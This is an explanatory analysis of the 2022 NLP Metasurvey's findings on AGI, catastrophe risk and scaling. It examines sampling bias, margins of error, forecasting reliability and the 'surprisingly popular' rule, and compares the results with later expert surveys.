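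Some respondents may have disagreed about catastrophe because they feared a disaster caused by human misuse of AI. The 36% who agreed include people who only weakly agreed, and perhaps some who were expressing a general unease about AI. The survey results can't show which effect was larger, so 36% could be too low or too high as a measure of how many respondents seriously feared a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.

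## Whether the respondents represent their field and can forecast AI

The published results come from 327 people in a target population of 6,323, or 5.2%. A low share is not a problem in itself. In a random sample, the error depends almost entirely on how many people answer, which is why pollsters can describe a whole country with a thousand interviews. For a share *p* of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is

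1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

For the 57% who saw recent work as a significant step toward AGI, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 327), or about 5.4 percentage points. If the respondents had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 52% to 62%, with its lower end just above half.

But the 327 respondents were people who happened to see an open invitation and chose to accept it, not a random sample, and the formula does not account for the error this can introduce. About 118 of them agreed that a catastrophe was plausible. Without any assumption about the 5,996 people in the target population who did not take part, the true share could be anywhere from 2% (118 ÷ 6,323), if they all disagreed, to 97%, if they all agreed.

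| Result | Range if the sample were random | Range with no assumptions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revolutionary change plausible, 73% | 68–78% | 4–99% |
| Significant steps toward AGI, 57% | 52–62% | 3–98% |
| Catastrophe plausible, 36% | 31–41% | 2–97% |
| Scaling is enough, 17% | 13–21% | 1–96% |

(These figures treat all 327 as having taken a side. Leaving out the non-answers would widen every range a little.)

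The extremes in the last column are not credible estimates, so it is more useful to ask how much non-respondents would have to differ from respondents to overturn a result. The majority on AGI disappears if 49.6% or fewer of the non-respondents would have agreed, which is about seven points below the respondents' rate. Most people in the field would believe in scaling alone only if non-respondents accepted it at three times the respondents' rate. The rejection of scaling is therefore fairly safe, but the slim majority on AGI could easily be a product of who answered.

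### How the respondents differed from the field

No one has a demographic profile of the target population. Michael and colleagues compared their respondents with the ACL's members as of summer 2021, a related but different group.

| | Respondents | ACL members |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 58% | 35% |
| Europe | 23% | 29% |
| Asia-Pacific | 8% | 26% |
| China | 3% | 9% |
| India | 1% | 5% |
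| Japan | 0.8% | 5% |
| Students | 35% | 53% |

The surplus of Americans probably raised the AGI figure compared with a more European sample. Americans were much more likely than Europeans to think language models could understand language, and people who thought so tended to see progress toward AGI. But the effect cannot have been large. Living in the United States had a correlation of no more than about 0.19 with any answer on AGI and major risks, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 19 points between Americans and everyone else. If the Americans who answered were typical of those who did not, cutting the American share from 58% to 35% would move the 57% AGI figure by at most 0.23 × 19, or about 4 points.

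The shortage of Asian researchers may have had the opposite effect. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, people who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years sooner than others did. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster was 10%, against 5% for people educated in North America or Europe. Many people who studied in Asia now work in the United States, so these figures are only a rough guide to what researchers in China or India would have said. Michael and colleagues also cite research showing that American and Chinese machine learning researchers tend to cite different people, so their opinions may not match.

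Of the respondents, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry. Academics were far more likely than industry researchers to think that private firms had too much influence on NLP (82% against 58%), so the survey's results on industry probably depend on this mix. Its effect on the AGI answers is less clear. Grace and colleagues found a median extinction estimate of 5% in both sectors, which suggests that having more industry respondents would not have changed the catastrophe result much.

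The respondents were also fairly senior, with 41% being faculty or senior managers. Students made up a smaller share of respondents than of ACL members, but Michael and colleagues point out that they may not be underrepresented relative to the target population, since many student members will not yet have two recent papers. Seniority may affect opinion. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, found that about 56% of students considered current language-model systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers did not. If opinion on AGI divided the same way in 2022, a more junior sample would have agreed more. But Grace and colleagues found that time in the field did not significantly affect when people expected human-level AI.

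The sample may also overrepresent Twitter users. More than three quarters of respondents used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP, and 37% had heard of the survey there. Nobody knows how many people in the target population used it, or whether those who did were more impressed by large models or more weary of them. Michael and colleagues argue that the results are still useful if much of the field's public discussion takes place on Twitter. That is reasonable for a study of how researchers misread each other in public, but it doesn't help estimate what the other 95% of the field thought.

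Interest in the subject may have mattered more than any of these characteristics. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. If people who had thought a lot about the question were also more likely to take the Metasurvey, the 36% figure is too high. The Metasurvey was partly protected from this bias because it invited people to a survey on controversies across NLP, and only four of its 32 statements concerned AGI and major risks.

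### Why the authors did not reweight the answers

Pollsters often correct a lopsided sample by giving some people's answers more weight than others'. Matching the ACL's membership would mean counting each respondent from Asia-Pacific about 3.3 times and each American about 0.6 times. Michael and colleagues decided against weighting for three reasons. They could weight only toward proxies such as ACL membership, which could add bias. Some groups were too small to give a meaningful signal. The few Asian residents who answered were also probably unusual among researchers in Asia, so counting them more heavily could make hidden differences worse.

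The numbers support the second reason. Asia-Pacific's 8% is about 26 people. Even if they had been a random sample of the region's researchers, an even split among them would have a margin of error of 19 points, and reweighting would give their answers a quarter of the total weight. The authors were right not to make a reweighted figure their headline. Publishing one alongside the raw figure would still have been worthwhile, because it would have shown whether the majority on AGI remained after reweighting.

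### Whether expertise in NLP helps with forecasting

If the 327 respondents represented the whole field, their answers would be good evidence of what NLP researchers believed. But several of the statements are about the future, and predicting it takes more than knowing how language models work. NLP researchers are well placed to judge whether a technique has room to improve. The effect of automation on society, though, also depends on wages, law and how fast firms adopt new tools, and the chance of a catastrophe depends partly on what governments and armies let AI systems control.

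Grace and colleagues argue that researchers are still worth asking because they know the technology and have watched it develop, and because somebody has to make educated guesses. Individual forecasts may be poor, but the average of many can be fairly accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The same paper also gives much of the case against relying on researchers' forecasts. Experts in other subjects have often forecast badly, and AI researchers are not known to be good at it. Their answers also change a great deal with the wording of the question. Its respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. The Metasurvey's statement on labour automation had a deadline of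 2100, between the two dates. It did not require full automation, so the two questions do not test it directly, but they show that a different phrasing can move researchers' expectations from this century into the next.

Averaging also cannot remove an error that nearly everyone shares. In 2022, AI Impacts, the research group behind these surveys, asked about 700 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and their combined forecast was 2060. When it asked mostly identical questions fourteen months later, the combined forecast was 2047. The 2023 survey covered more publication venues, but respondents from the two original venues held very similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample does not explain the shift. Researchers had apparently been surprised by the same events, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The Metasurvey's respondents also answered before those events.

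Estimates of extinction risk hardly changed over the same period. The median estimate of the chance that people would fail to control advanced AI, causing extinction or something similar, was 10% in both years. If NLP researchers reacted the same way, the Metasurvey's 57% figure for progress toward AGI went out of date faster than its 36% figure for catastrophe.

More recent forecasting exercises suggest that people find AI's technical progress easier to predict than its social effects. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the typical forecaster for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. Even a good record on benchmarks says little about who is right in the long run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports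 that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. (The second group did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant amount.)

### The "surprisingly popular" rule

Because the Metasurvey collected predictions as well as opinions, readers can try a method that Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017 for questions where most people may be wrong. It selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, rather than the most popular answer.

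Suppose 100 people are asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sixty say yes, and expect 90% of the others to say yes. Forty say no because they know the capital is Canberra, but they also know that many people think it is Sydney, so they expect 70% to say yes. On average, people predict that (60 × 90 + 40 × 70) ÷ 100 = 82% will say yes, but only 60% do. "No" gets 40% when people expected 18%, so the rule selects "no", which is correct. The rule works because the informed minority can predict the majority's mistake, while the majority underestimates how many people will disagree.

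In the Metasurvey, 73% agreed that revolutionary change was plausible and the prediction was 57%, so the rule selects "agree" by 16 points. On catastrophe, 64% disagreed and the prediction was 63%, so the rule selects "disagree", but a one-point gap is too small to be meaningful. A simple majority vote gives the same answer in both cases.

Michael and colleagues do not treat the surprisingly popular answers as true. The rule for choosing these answers works best on factual questions that a well-informed minority can already answer, but nobody in 2022 could already know what would happen in the rest of the century. Michael and colleagues describe the rule's results on predictions of future events as positive but more mixed. They still think it is worth asking why some answers were more popular than expected.

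The 73% agreement could be surprisingly popular without reflecting hidden knowledge. If half the respondents knew exactly how their colleagues would answer and the other half had no idea and guessed 50%, the average prediction would be 61.5%, and actual agreement would exceed it by more than 11 points. Selection bias could have the same effect. If the respondents were more impressed by AI than their colleagues, the rule would have selected "agree" even if their predictions about the field were perfect.

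### Other surveys of experts

Later surveys had different respondents and asked different things, so their percentages do not form a trend.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasurvey, May–June 2022 | 327 NLP authors | Is recent work a significant step toward AGI? | 57% agreed |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | About 700 authors from two AI venues | When is there a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2060 |
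| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six AI venues | Same question | 2047 |
| Højer and colleagues, November 2024–January 2025 | 303 researchers in several fields | Are current language-model systems intelligent? | 29% agreed |

Only the two AI Impacts surveys are close enough to the Metasurvey to compare directly. The 2023 one also had a better sample. Its organisers emailed everyone on a list of authors, described the subject only vaguely to avoid attracting people with strong opinions, and heard from 15% of the working addresses. They looked for signs that non-respondents would have answered differently and found none that would change the results much. A 15% response rate still leaves plenty of room for bias, but the organisers knew whom they had invited.

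The 29% in the survey by Højer and colleagues does not necessarily mean that opinion fell from the Metasurvey's 57%, because a system can be a significant step toward general intelligence without being intelligent. The survey's 303 respondents also included neuroscientists, linguists and cognitive scientists. Like the Metasurvey, it relied on mailing lists and social media, and its respondents were mostly Western academics. When asked about future systems based on similar technology, 40% expected them to be intelligent.

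In their one comparison with the Metasurvey, Højer and colleagues see a change in opinion since 2022. Metasurvey respondents split evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language, while only about a third of respondents to the later survey marked "understanding" as something current systems lack. This is weak evidence of a change, because the 2022 statement was about what some model could do in principle, and respondents may leave a box unticked without believing that current systems have the ability. In the same list, 47% did not mark embodiment as lacking, although ChatGPT has no body.

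A 2025 Pew Research Center survey covered how American adults and AI experts view AI, but did not establish what respondents meant by "AI". Another 2025 survey, in a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, found scepticism that neural networks alone would produce human-level general intelligence. This is in line with the Metasurvey's 17% figure for scaled-up versions of 2022 techniques, although neural networks are a broader category.

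The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts made in 2026 by AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and members of the public. One question was when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. This kind of question is much better than the Metasurvey's for testing forecasters because it specifies a benchmark and a success rate and should have an answer within a few years.

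### What has happened since 2022

The strongest AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the public's forecast of 2037 for software tasks looks much too late, and the experts' forecast of 2030 may be as well. But the Forecasting Research Institute's question requires 80% success on a fixed benchmark, which is a stricter standard than "often", so this does not yet settle it.

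This progress supports the 57% who agreed with the statement over the 43% who disagreed. The statement's examples of recent work were language modelling and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), which today's leading systems combine. A sceptic can still reply that AGI requires something these systems lack, and no benchmark can disprove that, because the survey let each respondent define AGI.

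The 17% is harder to judge. Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that more training data had brought further gains, but that the best models also used new techniques such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on a written set of principles. Later models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before answering. Whether these developments support the majority depends on what counts as an "established existing technique". One can see o1 as a new method, which would mean that scaling alone was not enough, or as reinforcement learning applied to a bigger language model, which would mean that 2022's techniques went much further than most respondents expected. The statement also covered the whole century, so four years of progress cannot settle it.

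Some of the Metasurvey's other predictions can be checked sooner. By 2030 we should know whether one of the five most-cited systems takes clear inspiration from recent decades of linguistics or cognitive science, which 61% thought likely. By 2032 we will know whether funding and jobs in NLP have fallen to half their peak or less, as 30% expected. The statements on revolutionary change and catastrophe run to the end of the century and are only about whether these outcomes are plausible, so reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would not show that the 36% were wrong to think one could happen.
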